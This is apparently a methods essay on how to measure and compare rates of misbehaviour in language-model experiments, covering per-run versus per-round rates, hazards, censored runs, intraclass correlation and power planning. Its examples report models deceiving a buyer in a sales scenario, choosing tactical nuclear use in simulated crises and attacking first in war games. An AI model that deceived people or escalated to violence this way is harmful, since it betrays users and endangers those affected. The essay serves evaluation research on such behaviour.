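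An analyst can choose between the two rates without noticing, simply by choosing a statistical method. A mean of run rates weights every run equally, while an ordinary regression on rounds weights every round equally. A mixed-effects model uses weights in between, which depend on run length and the intraclass correlation. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, a 10-round run with 80% deception and a 40-round run with 10% deception get weights of about 46% and 54%, giving an average of 42%. Kahan and colleagues warn that when cluster size is informative, such a model can give biased estimates of both the per-run and per-round averages, and that a larger sample does not remove the bias.

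### Nuclear weapons in 21 simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a war-gaming study, shows how far apart these rates can be in real data. Three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides chose at the same time. The 30 available actions ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each action a number, which the models did not see. Nuclear signalling began at 125, tactical nuclear use at 450, and threats of strategic strikes at 850, while all-out nuclear war was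 1000. The side that acted more aggressively usually gained territory, and a side that gained enough won at once. Nine games had no deadline beyond a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

Payne reports that Claude used tactical nuclear weapons at least once in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Each model's total is 14 games because its game against itself counts twice, once for each side, so the percentages are 12, 11 and 9 out of 14.

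The paper does not give the share of all choices that were nuclear, but its other figures imply a share between about 5% and 9%. Payne reports that the models chose to return to their starting positions 45 times, or 6.9% of all choices, which implies about 652 choices in total. That is close to the 658 expected from two sides in 329 turns. Of the 42 sides in the 21 games, 32 (12 + 11 + 9) crossed the nuclear threshold at least once, so there were at least 32 nuclear choices. Payne also counts 28 turns on which a model took an action at 450 or above and another turn followed. This count leaves out the last turn of each game, when each of those 32 sides could have made one more nuclear choice, so there were at most 60.

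Payne gives the approximate number of forecasts each model made, one per choice, which allows the same calculation for each model.

| Model | Games with nuclear use | Choices | Nuclear choices, fewest to most possible | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 (86%) | about 190 | 12 to 24 | 6% to 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 (79%) | about 180 | 11 to 20 | 6% to 11% |
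| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 (64%) | about 280 | 9 to 16 | 3% to 6% |

Nuclear use can be rare per choice and still occur in nearly every game, because an average game contained 31 choices. If choices were independent, a 5% rate per choice would produce nuclear use in 80% of games of that length, and a 9% rate in 95%.

Game length and behaviour are clearly linked in this experiment. Games averaged 21.6 turns without a deadline and 11.1 with one. A game could also end early if one side escalated and won territory, or last longer if both sides held back. GPT-5.2's game against itself ran the full 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. It supplied 80 of GPT-5.2's roughly 280 choices, or 29%, although it was only one of the model's 13 separate games. GPT-5.2's low share of nuclear choices is therefore due in good part to this one game.

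Game length does not explain the difference between games with and without deadlines. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its 6 games without a deadline and in all 8 with one. Games with deadlines were about half as long and so gave it fewer chances, which should have lowered the any-occurrence rate. But they also used different scenarios, so, as Payne acknowledges, he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. One scenario with a deadline included the statement that "success requires decisive nuclear action", which would encourage escalation whatever the game's length.

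### What the reported 95% counts

Most readers met this study through one figure, 95%, but accounts differ on what it measures. In the headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), it refers to signalling. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reports it as the share of matches in which the weapons were actually used, 20 out of 21.

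Payne's paper contains both versions of the 95% figure. In the results on escalation, Payne writes that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games and that tactical use was less common. In a later discussion of the nuclear taboo, he writes that 95% of games saw tactical nuclear use. The press reports of tactical use therefore follow the paper, and Payne repeats the claim in the university's press release.

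The two statements can both be true because the signalling figure counts games in which both sides signalled, while the tactical figure counts games in which at least one side used a weapon. Of the 42 sides, 41 signalled and 32 crossed the tactical threshold, so use was less common than signalling. Those 32 sides could be spread over 20 games, for instance if both sides crossed the threshold in 12 games and one side did in 8. The remaining game would be GPT-5.2 against itself.

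Payne counts every action at 450 or above as tactical use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities, and the descriptions the models saw did not involve firing anything. A side that jumped straight to such a threat would therefore count as having used a weapon. The simulation also included random accidents, which replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one 5% to 15% of the time and could turn a threat into a strike. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a lower action and an accident escalated it. Analysts should exclude accidents when measuring what the models chose and include them when studying how crises end.

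Widening the definition has an even larger effect. When Payne asks whether threats made opponents back down, he also counts 268 "nuclear-level actions", or 41% of all choices. The count is evidently this high because it includes signalling.

### The chance of a first occurrence

In the chain of messages from the first section, the pooled rate settles near 35%, but a run that starts honestly has a hazard of only 11% in each later round. The pooled rate is higher because each lie lasts five messages on average. A developer who wants to prevent the first lie should look at the hazard, and one who wants the model to correct itself should look at how long lies last.

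The pooled rate is not useful when a run ends the first time the behaviour occurs. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had two copies of a model play a game in which each chose to attack or do nothing in every period. A player did best by attacking a peaceful opponent and worst by being attacked while peaceful, but both players did better with lasting peace than if both attacked. The game ended at the first attack or after 10 periods, though the players knew only that the number of periods was unknown. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini) played 20 games each, and Chupilkin treated the game as the unit of analysis.

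Of these 80 games, 52 ended in war, 51 of them in the first period and one in the second. The other 28 stayed peaceful for all 10 periods. The any-occurrence rate is therefore 65%. The games contained 51 + 2 + 280 = 333 periods, so the pooled rate is 52/333 = 16%, which doesn't match the rate of war in any period. The pooled rate also depends on the maximum number of periods set in the program. If the maximum had been 40 and the peaceful games had stayed peaceful, the pooled rate would have been 4%, with the same 52 wars.

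The hazard, the share of games still at peace that end in war in a given period, gives a much clearer picture. It was 64% in the first period (51 of 80 games), 3% in the second (1 of the remaining 29), and zero after that. A supervisor who wanted to stop attacks in this game would therefore have to act before the first move.

Chupilkin also ran 80 games in each of three variants: one let the players send each other public messages, one had three players, and one told the two players that there would be exactly 10 periods. The table gives the number of wars out of the games still peaceful at the start of each stretch. It groups the middle periods together because the paper does.

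| Version | Period 1 | Period 2 | Periods 3 to 9 | Period 10 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 51 of 80 | 1 of 29 | 0 of 28 | 0 of 28 | 28 |
| Public messages | 33 of 80 | 1 of 47 | 0 of 46 | 0 of 46 | 46 |
| Three players | 59 of 80 | 0 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 2 of 17 | 15 |
| Known end | 60 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 18 of 19 | 1 of 1 | 0 |

The game with a known end produced war every time. Chupilkin reports an average of 1.7 peaceful periods before war in this version, and concludes that the known end mostly moved conflict to the start instead of producing attacks near the end. This is true of the 60 games that ended at once. But the average implies that the 18 wars in the middle stretch began in period 8 on average. Players who got past the opening usually kept the peace for most of the game and attacked shortly before the end, and the average hides this late defection. In the basic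 game, by contrast, all 28 games that reached period 3 stayed peaceful.

The hazard can fall even if the models don't become calmer as a game goes on. In the example where half the runs never misbehave and half do so in 20% of rounds, the hazard falls from 10% in round 1 to 2.4% in round 10 and 0.3% in round 20. No run changes its behaviour, but runs drop out of the count once they misbehave, so those left are increasingly the ones that never do. Something similar happened in the basic war game, where Claude Sonnet never attacked and its 20 games made up most of the 28 that stayed peaceful. Calculating the hazard separately for each model removes the part of the effect caused by differences between models, but runs of the same model can also differ in lasting ways.

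### Runs that end without the behaviour

When a run ends before the behaviour occurs, the experimenter knows only that it would have first occurred later, if at all. Statisticians call such a run censored. The 28 peaceful games are censored at period 10.

It is a mistake to drop the censored runs from the average, or to count the behaviour as occurring when the run stopped. In the basic war game, dropping the censored runs gives an average of 0.02 peaceful periods before war, which is correct for the games that had a war but very misleading as a summary of all 80. Counting each of the 28 games without a war as having 10 peaceful periods before one gives an average of 3.5, which would grow if the program allowed longer games.

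The hazard handles censored runs without any pretence. A run counts in the denominator for every round it completed and then leaves the count. To get the probability that a run remains free of the behaviour through round t, multiply the chances of getting through each round:

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ)

where h₁ is the hazard in round 1, and so on. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for survival times. For the basic war game it gives (29/80) × (28/29) = 35%, which is just the share of peaceful games, since all of them stopped at the same point.

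The method matters when runs stop at different points. Suppose the model first deceives the buyer in round 3 in two of ten sales runs. Four more runs end after round 5 without a lie. In the last four, the model first lies in round 8 in two and stays honest through round 20 in the other two. The any-occurrence rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The hazards are 2/10 in round 3 and 2/4 in round 8, so the estimated chance of reaching round 20 without a lie is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the chance of a lie by then is 60%. The second figure is higher because it accounts for lies that might have occurred if the four short runs had continued.

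This estimate assumes that the runs that stopped early would have continued like the others. That is reasonable if a fixed limit on rounds or a computer failure stopped them, but doubtful if the cause was related to the behaviour, for example if honest answers closed the sale quickly. Payne's games have this problem because most of them ended when one side won enough territory, and a side that held back from nuclear weapons was more likely to lose ground to an aggressive opponent. The games therefore probably stopped early for the players whose later choices would have been most informative.

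The correction is unnecessary for some questions. If a completed sale really does end the conversation, the model has no further chance to lie to that buyer. The risk per deployment is then 40%, and the 60% describes conversations that would never take place.

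## Planning how many runs and rounds to collect

Once the experimenter has settled the unit and the rate, she has to decide how much data to collect. She can add rounds by starting more runs or by making each run longer, but the two usually don't give her the same amount of information. She can work out the difference with a short calculation before the experiment.

### Variance between and within runs

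Suppose each run in a condition has its own underlying rate of deception. These rates vary around the condition's average, and their variance is the between-run variance, V. Within a run, the model deceives in some rounds and not in others, which gives the within-run variance, W. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total that lies between runs:

ICC = V / (V + W)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between two rounds from the same run. These rounds share only the run's own deviation, so their covariance is the between-run variance, V. Dividing V by the variance of a single round gives the ICC.

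Now take the average over the m rounds of one run. Variation between rounds partly averages out and contributes only W/m. The run's own deviation is present in every round, so it still contributes V. Averaging over k independent runs divides both by k, and the variance of the condition's mean is

V/k + W/(km)

More runs reduce both terms, while more rounds per run reduce only the second. If all km rounds were independent, the variance would be (V + W)/(km). The design effect is the ratio of the two variances:

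(mV + W) / (V + W) = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of rounds by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent rounds that would give an equally precise estimate. For a single run, it cannot exceed 1/ICC, however long the run. This limit can be close to 1 when a language model rates the same item repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one highly consistent model were equivalent to 1.116 independent ratings and twenty were equivalent to 1.123, with a limit of 1.130.

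### The intraclass correlation in the sales data

An analysis of variance estimates V and W from two mean squares. The between-run mean square uses the difference between each run's rate and its condition's average. The squares of these ten differences add up to 0.41, and multiplying by the 20 rounds per run and dividing by 8 (ten runs minus two condition averages) gives 1.025. Within a run with rate p, the squared differences between the rounds and the run's rate add up to 20 × p(1 − p). The total over all runs is 23.55, and dividing it by 190 (200 rounds minus ten run averages) gives a within-run mean square of 0.124.

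If rounds were independent, the between-run and within-run mean squares would be about equal, but here the between-run mean square (1.025) is about eight times the within-run mean square (0.124). On average, the within-run mean square equals W and the between-run mean square equals W + mV. The estimates are therefore W = 0.124 and V = (1.025 − 0.124)/20 = 0.045, and the ICC is V/(V + W) = 0.045/0.169 = 0.27.

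The subtraction is necessary because run rates would differ somewhat by chance even if every run had the same underlying rate. Skipping it gives an ICC of 0.29 here, and the error is larger when runs are short. The estimate of V can be negative if runs differ less than chance predicts. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) sets negative values to zero, as is usual, before calculating a design effect.

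With an ICC of 0.27, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.27 = 6.1, so the 200 rounds provide about as much information as 33 independent ones. The standard error of the difference between the conditions is √(2 × (0.045/5 + 0.124/100)) = 0.143, or 14.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 in the z-test. The separate ICC estimates are 0.18 for condition A and 0.30 for condition B, but with five runs each, this gap is only weak evidence that the true ICCs differ.

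### Longer runs or more runs

In the ten-run experiment, doubling each run to 40 rounds would raise the effective sample size from 33 to 35, or by about 6%. Doubling the number of runs instead would raise it to 66. With only ten runs, the effective sample size would stay below 38 however many rounds each run had.

More runs can still be the worse purchase if they are expensive to start. In *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a review of planning formulas for trials that assign whole groups to a treatment, Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015) give the cluster size that minimises the variance for a fixed budget. In terms of runs and rounds it is

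m = √((cost per run / cost per round) × (1 − ICC) / ICC)

where the cost per run covers only what it takes to start one. Suppose this equals the cost of ten rounds. The formula then gives √(10 × 0.73/0.27) = 5.2, or about five rounds per run. The original ten runs of 20 rounds cost as much as 300 rounds. For the same money the experimenter could have had 20 runs of five rounds, and those 100 rounds would have been worth 48 independent ones instead of 33. If starting a run cost no more than one round, the best length would be two rounds, and if it cost as much as 100 rounds, 17.

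Later rounds often cost more than early ones because the program sends the whole transcript to the model each time. This favours even shorter runs. But an experimenter studying 20-message conversations still needs 20-message runs, whatever the formula gives.

The formula also assumes that any two rounds in a run are equally correlated, as they are when runs differ in some lasting way. In the chain of messages from the first section, each message depended on the one before it and the influence faded, so the ICC depends on run length. It is 0.51 in 5-round runs, 0.34 in 10-round runs and 0.20 in 20-round runs. Someone who used 0.20 to plan 5-round runs would expect a design effect of 1.8 and get 3.0. Longer runs would also help much more than the formula predicts. Going from 20 to 40 rounds would raise the effective size by 86% instead of 9%. Comparing the ICC of the first ten rounds with that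 of all 20 gives a rough check. A clear drop suggests fading influence, though with only a few runs it could easily be chance.

If run lengths vary, planning with the average length gives too few runs. For analyses that weight each run by its length, Rutterford and colleagues multiply the average length in the design effect by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. With a mean of 20 rounds and a standard deviation of 10, this raises the design effect from 6.1 to 7.4. They recommend a correction like this when CV exceeds 0.23.

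### How many runs a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test declares a difference when there really is one of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. With a 5% threshold, this requires the true difference to be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero, where 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. Solving for the number of runs per condition gives

k = 2.8² × 2(V + W/m) / Δ² + 1

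where Δ is the difference the experimenter wants to detect. The extra run corrects for using the normal distribution, which is too optimistic with few runs. For the 25-point difference in the sales example, k = 7.85 × 2 × (0.045 + 0.124/20)/0.25² + 1 = 13.9, so the experiment needs 14 runs per condition. This assumes an unpaired t-test with one rate per run. If the rounds were independent, 40 rounds per condition would be enough, which is only two runs.

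The next table repeats the calculation for other run lengths, with the same V and W. It gives resource use in rounds, again counting the start of a run as equivalent to ten rounds.

| Rounds per run | Design effect | Effective size of ten runs | Runs per condition for 80% power | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | 44 | 968 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 24 | 19 | 570 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 29 | 16 | 640 |
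| 20 | 6.1 | 33 | 14 | 840 |
| 40 | 11.4 | 35 | 14 | 1,400 |

No run length brings the requirement below 13 runs per condition.

An any-occurrence rate gives one yes-or-no value per run, so the factor 2(V + W/m) becomes p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the expected shares of runs with the behaviour in the two conditions. Detecting a rise from 60% to 90% takes about 30 runs per condition, however long the runs are.

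Δ should be the smallest difference that would matter to the experimenter, which may be far smaller than the one she hopes to find. With the same V and W, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 82 runs per condition. She needs fewer if she can use matched pairs of runs, since a correlation of 0.5 between paired runs halves the variance of the difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that the paired formula typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one in 40 comparisons of models that had answered the same questions.

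*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) uses the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the design would detect with 80% power. Some researchers instead calculate power after an experiment from the difference they observed, but this only restates the p-value. For two groups of five runs, the minimum detectable effect is (2.31 + 0.89) × 14.3 = 46 points, where 2.31 and 0.89 are the t-distribution values corresponding to 1.96 and 0.84. The sales experiment was therefore likely to miss even a 25-point difference.

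### How little a small pilot reveals

The calculation of 14 runs treats V and W as known, but they were estimated from only ten runs. If the run rates are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the ICC is about 0.12 to 0.60. With the total variance held at 0.169, the lower end would require 8 runs per condition and the upper end 28.

A smaller pilot can be almost useless for this purpose. If the main experiment will use the same run length as the pilot, the experimenter can estimate V + W/m directly as the variance of the run rates, without the ICC. Suppose the true variance is 0.051, as found above, and she estimates it from three pilot runs per condition. In 95% of such pilots, the formula would give between 3 and 37 runs per condition. About 59% of the pilots would underestimate the variance and so tend to give too few runs.

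*How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2015), a medical statistics paper, also found in simulations that sample sizes based on pilots are likely to be too low and very imprecise unless the pilot has many clusters and many people. Pilots for cluster randomised trials have only eight clusters on average, according to *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials*. A pilot of a few runs is still worth doing, because it can reveal a broken prompt or a behaviour that never occurs.

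An experimenter who is unsure of the ICC can plan over a range of values. For 20-round runs and a 25-point difference, 80% power requires 8 runs per condition at an ICC of 0.1, 12 at 0.2, 20 at 0.4 and 28 at 0.6. She can then choose the largest number she is able to run and report the highest ICC at which that number still gives 80% power. *Mental health first aid training for high school teachers*, a trial in Australian schools, was planned without knowing the ICC and considered values from 0.01 to 0.10, which required 10 to 28 schools. It used 0.05, because earlier research suggested that most values would be below that, and aimed for at least 18 schools. It recruited 16, of which 14 took part as planned.

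Simulation can handle designs that have no simple formula. For the sales experiment it would go as follows:

1. Choose the average rate in each condition, the ICC and the number of runs and rounds.
2. Draw a rate for each run from a beta distribution, which produces values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are p(1 − ICC)/ICC and (1 − p)(1 − ICC)/ICC, where p is the condition's average rate.
3. Draw the number of deceptive messages in each run, using that run's rate.
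4. Apply the planned test and record whether it declares a difference.
5. Repeat this 1,000 times. The share of experiments in which the test declares a difference is the power.

If both conditions have the same average rate in step 1, the final share is the false-positive rate. To study fading influence, the experimenter can instead draw each message with a probability that depends on the previous message. *A post-market cluster randomized controlled trial*, a nursing-home study of a continence-care product, estimated power from 1,000 simulated studies with an ICC of 0.25 and 3 to 9 residents per cluster. Power was 86.4% with 16 clusters, and the planners decided to recruit 20 clusters in case some dropped out.

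### Planning from earlier results

Results from earlier experiments can take the place of a pilot. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well earlier results predict the precision of a new evaluation. The clusters here are sources of benchmark problems, such as the template behind several variants of a maths problem (GSM-Symbolic) or the software repository behind several programming tasks (SWE-bench Verified). Qiu estimated the ICC from part of the data and used it to predict how much less precise a score becomes when the same number of problems come from fewer sources. The study then compared this prediction with the spread of scores in the rest of the data.

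In GSM-Symbolic the ICC was about 0.74, so a second variant of a template added little information. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. Using pilot data on 15 other questions, Qiu predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.49, and it grew by a factor of 3.52.

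The simple design effect predicted a factor of only √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8. It assumes an unlimited supply of templates, but the 100 used were a large share of those available, and results vary less from sample to sample when each sample includes most of the pool. Qiu corrects for this by multiplying the between-source variance by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources drawn and T the number available. The factor 1 − q in Abadie and colleagues' formula works the same way. An experimenter who draws eight scenarios from a fixed list of ten needs this correction if her claim covers only that list. Fresh runs of one prompt don't need it, because she can always start another.

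Tasks from the same repository in SWE-bench Verified were much less alike, with an ICC of about 0.035. Results from ten earlier systems predicted the typical loss of precision for 119 others to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. Results from only three earlier systems predicted it nearly as well. Forty tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random.

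These close matches are medians. Individual predictions for GSM-Symbolic had errors from −13% to +16%, and with only six pilot questions the range for the ten-template design widened to between −38% and +20%. Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources. The ICC also varied between systems on the same SWE-bench tasks, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073, so Qiu suggests planning a new model's experiment with the old model's value and estimating the ICC again from the new results.

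The same study shows that an outside ICC can also be used after the experiment, to correct a confidence interval. With 100 problems from ten templates, a nominal 95% interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only about half the time. Multiplying its width by the square root of the pilot's design effect raised coverage to 93%. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds, coverage reached only 76% after the same correction. An any-occurrence rate also measures whether something happens at least once, so an ICC estimated for a per-round rate may not carry over to it.

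### Published values and what they cluster

Most published ICCs for language models come from fresh runs of the same question. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) used questions from GAIA and a random sample of 50 from FRAMES, which tests finding and combining information from several documents. They ran each agent 64 times per question, except for one expensive agent, which they ran 8 times. They treat a high ICC as a sign of reliability because, in their data, it means that questions differ in difficulty and the agent is consistent on each of them. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30 and GPT-5 had 0.63.

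When results vary much more between questions than within them, repeating a question adds little. Mustahsan and colleagues consider a budget of 400 runs where the variance between questions is five times the variance within them. Running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. Their basic formula for the standard error treats all runs as independent, so it gives the same value for both designs.

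*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies the same split of the variance to coding problems. Its formula implies that unlimited repeats can remove at most a fraction 1 − ICC of the variance present with one run per problem. At temperature zero, even that small reduction almost disappears. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, runs each of its 225 short scenarios 30 times. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 (√30) times too small, the factor expected if all 30 runs of a scenario gave the same answer.

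Other studies use larger or more deliberate groupings. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents operate specialised scientific models and repeated each of 432 configurations five times per task. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 46% of the variance in scores lay between configurations and 54% between repeats of the same configuration. The 46% depends partly on how different the experimenters made the configurations. Kotawala grouped the questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, into its 14 subjects and measured the difference between two models on each question. Most of the ICCs were tiny, but with about 859 questions per subject, an ICC of 0.036 gave a design effect of 31.5. In runs of 20 rounds, the same ICC would give a design effect of only 1.7.

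| Observations | Cluster | ICC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh runs | GAIA question | 0.30 to 0.77 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| Fresh runs | FRAMES question | 0.50 to 0.71 | Mustahsan and colleagues |
| Repeated ratings | Item rated | 0.50 to 0.93 | *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* |
| Fresh runs | Agent configuration | 0.46, or 0.39 with failed attempts included | Wiedmann and colleagues |
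| Maths problems | Template | about 0.74 | Qiu |
| Programming tasks | Repository | about 0.035 | Qiu |
| Differences between two models | MMLU-Pro subject | median 0.001, highest 0.036 | Kotawala |

None of these values is a correlation between rounds. Runs of the same GAIA question resemble each other because they share the question, while messages in a sales run do so because they share a history. All the sales runs use the same scenario, so differences between scenarios do not affect their ICC. An ICC of 0.7 for questions can help an experimenter decide how many scenarios to write, but not how long each run should be.

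*Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* comes closer, because it measures how much agents that interact within a run resemble each other. Its design effect for eight agents is 1 + 7 × ICC. But it still doesn't give an ICC for rounds, and the best guide to that is a set of earlier transcripts from a similar game, with a similar model and runs of similar length.

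### Adding runs after seeing the results

Suppose the experimenter gets a p-value of 0.12 from five runs per condition, adds five more to each, and tests again. The second test adds another chance of a false positive. If the conditions do not differ, the probability that at least one test gives a p-value below 0.05 is, for large samples, about 8% with two equally spaced tests, 14% with five, and 19% with ten. If she kept adding runs and testing without limit, she would eventually find a "significant" difference.

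She can use the extra runs if she plans for repeated testing. With two equally spaced tests, requiring a p-value below 0.029 each time keeps the overall false-positive rate at about 5%. Other tests let her check the results after every new observation, but they need stronger evidence. When Kotawala applied such a test to neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro ranking, the required sample grew 2.15-fold, and one gap with an ordinary p-value of 0.00006 no longer met the target.

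She can also decide when to stop based on precision instead of significance. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) suggests collecting data until the confidence interval is as narrow as the researcher decided in advance, whether or not it contains zero. For the sales experiment, an interval of 10 points to each side would take about 41 runs per condition. The rule needs a minimum number of runs, because the first few can give similar results by chance, making the interval narrow enough to stop too early.

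Another option is to update the planned number of runs partway through, using only the spread of the run rates and not the difference between conditions. Medical researchers call this an internal pilot. Rutterford and colleagues caution that nobody knows how early an interim ICC becomes stable enough to rely on.

If she has already looked at the difference without a plan, the cleanest solution is to treat the first ten runs as a pilot and test the hypothesis only on new runs. Extending the old runs beyond round 20 would not solve the problem, because it would add little information and her decision to continue would still depend on the first result.

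### What to fix in advance

Lin recommends registering the unit of analysis, the stopping rule and the handling of multiple comparisons before the main experiment. The plan for a repeat of the sales experiment could specify 20 runs per condition in random order, with 20 messages per run and one version of the model. After the last run, an unpaired t-test at the 5% level would compare the share of deceptive messages in each run between conditions. If the total variance is as estimated, this sample gives 80% power to detect a 25-point difference up to an ICC of 0.4.

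The plan should also cover runs that end early. The experimenter can replace a run if the software crashes at message 12 for reasons unrelated to the conversation. But if the model ends the conversation itself, that is part of its behaviour, and replacing the run would bias the result. Rutterford and colleagues suggest adding one or two clusters per condition to allow for the loss of whole clusters.

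Extra comparisons need a rule too, because an experimenter who tries six prompts with three ways of scoring has 18 chances of a false positive. Lin advises naming one or a few main comparisons and correcting for their number, for example with Holm's method. With three comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. All other comparisons count as exploratory, including those with prompts the experimenter tried and abandoned.

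Prompts usually need some trial and error before they work, so it is hard to register everything at the start. Lin proposes registering twice, first the plan for developing and checking the measurements, and then the final design before collecting the main data.

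## Comparing conditions with one number per run

The plan for repeating the sales experiment ended with a t-test on the share of deceptive messages in each run. The same analysis works on the ten runs already collected. The experimenter reduces each run to one number, plots the numbers, and tests them as independent observations.

### From ten runs to a p-value

The researcher can use any number that describes a whole run, provided she calculates it the same way in both conditions. It could be the share of deceptive messages, the share among the first ten messages, or whether the run contained a lie. The choice depends on the rate she decided to measure. If she uses the share of deceptive messages, the runs in condition A score 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 35%, and those in condition B score 5%, 15%, 25%, 60% and 70%.

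The plot needs only one dot per run on a scale from 0% to 100%, with a row for each condition. With so few runs, it shows nearly all the information in the test, including details that a mean and a p-value don't show. In B, the average is 35% but no run lies between 25% and 60%, a gap that a bar chart of the two averages would hide.

The usual test for two such groups is Welch's t-test, which allows them to have different variances. The variance of the run rates is 0.021 in A and 0.081 in B. The standard error of the difference is the square root of each variance divided by its number of runs, added together:

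√(0.021/5 + 0.081/5) = 0.143

The difference of 0.25 is 1.75 standard errors from zero, so t = 1.75. Because the variances come from only a few runs, Welch's test compares this value with a t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its exact shape depends on the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information there is about the variance:

(a + b)² / (a²/(k₁ − 1) + b²/(k₂ − 1))

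Here a and b are the two terms under the square root, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of runs. The result is about 6 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.13 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.60. This interval is consistent with any effect of the threat from a 10-point decrease in the deception rate to a 60-point increase. The z-test on rounds gave an interval of 14 to 36 points for the same data.

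The p-value of 0.12 quoted earlier came from Student's t-test, which assumes equal variances and has 8 degrees of freedom. The two tests nearly agree here because the conditions have the same number of runs. With 12 runs in A, 3 in B and the same variances as before, Student's test would give a standard error of 0.113 and Welch's 0.170. Student's is smaller because it pools the variances, and most of the pooled estimate comes from A, whose runs vary less. Welch's test is therefore the safer default. It is still an approximation, and *k-Sample t-Test Redux* (2013) calls the comparison of means with unequal variances one of the oldest problems in statistics.

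### Correlation within a run is already in the spread

Let Yₜ be 1 if the message in round t is deceptive and 0 if it is honest. A run's rate is the average of its m values, and the variance of that average is

(1/m²) × Σₛ Σₜ Cov(Yₛ, Yₜ)

where the sums go over all pairs of rounds. If rounds are independent, as the z-test assumes, only the m terms with s = t remain.

The t-test doesn't require estimates of any of these terms. Five runs provide five separate draws of the whole average, and the spread of those draws already reflects every covariance. The calculation is the same whether a hidden defect made a run deceptive throughout or each lie made the next one more likely. It also works if rounds offset each other, which would make the run rates closer together.

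Comparing conditions this way still assumes that the runs are independent, that each run's number is an unbiased measurement of the quantity of interest, and that the numbers are roughly normally distributed. Randomising the order of runs and starting each one from a fresh context helps keep them independent. The measurements become biased if the experimenter discards runs for reasons connected with the behaviour. Normality is often doubtful for rates of misbehaviour, which tend to be zero in many runs and high in a few.

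### The justification for t-tests on a few estimates

Textbooks usually introduce the t-test for single measurements that all have the same variance. Run rates can differ in precision, for example because some runs are longer. Ibragimov and Müller (2010) showed in *t-statistic based correlation and heterogeneity robust inference* that this need not invalidate the test. They propose dividing correlated data into independent groups, estimating the quantity of interest in each group, and applying an ordinary t-test to the estimates.

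Their argument relies on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely about independent normal observations with the same mean but different variances. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the false-positive rate is exactly 5% when all the variances are equal and no higher when they differ. The result holds for two or more groups and for any significance threshold up to 8.3%.

Having few groups makes real effects harder to detect. Ibragimov and Müller calculate that, when variances are equal, the maximum loss of power compared with a test that uses the true variance is 32 percentage points with 4 groups, 13 with 8 and 5.8 with 16. A better estimate of the variance would therefore help little with 16 independent runs, but it would help a lot with 4 if the researcher could justify the extra assumptions.

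They also found that, with four groups of equal variance, the false-positive rate rose above 7.5% only when the correlation between neighbouring groups exceeded 0.18. Slight hardware drift during an experiment is therefore unlikely to invalidate a t-test on a few runs.

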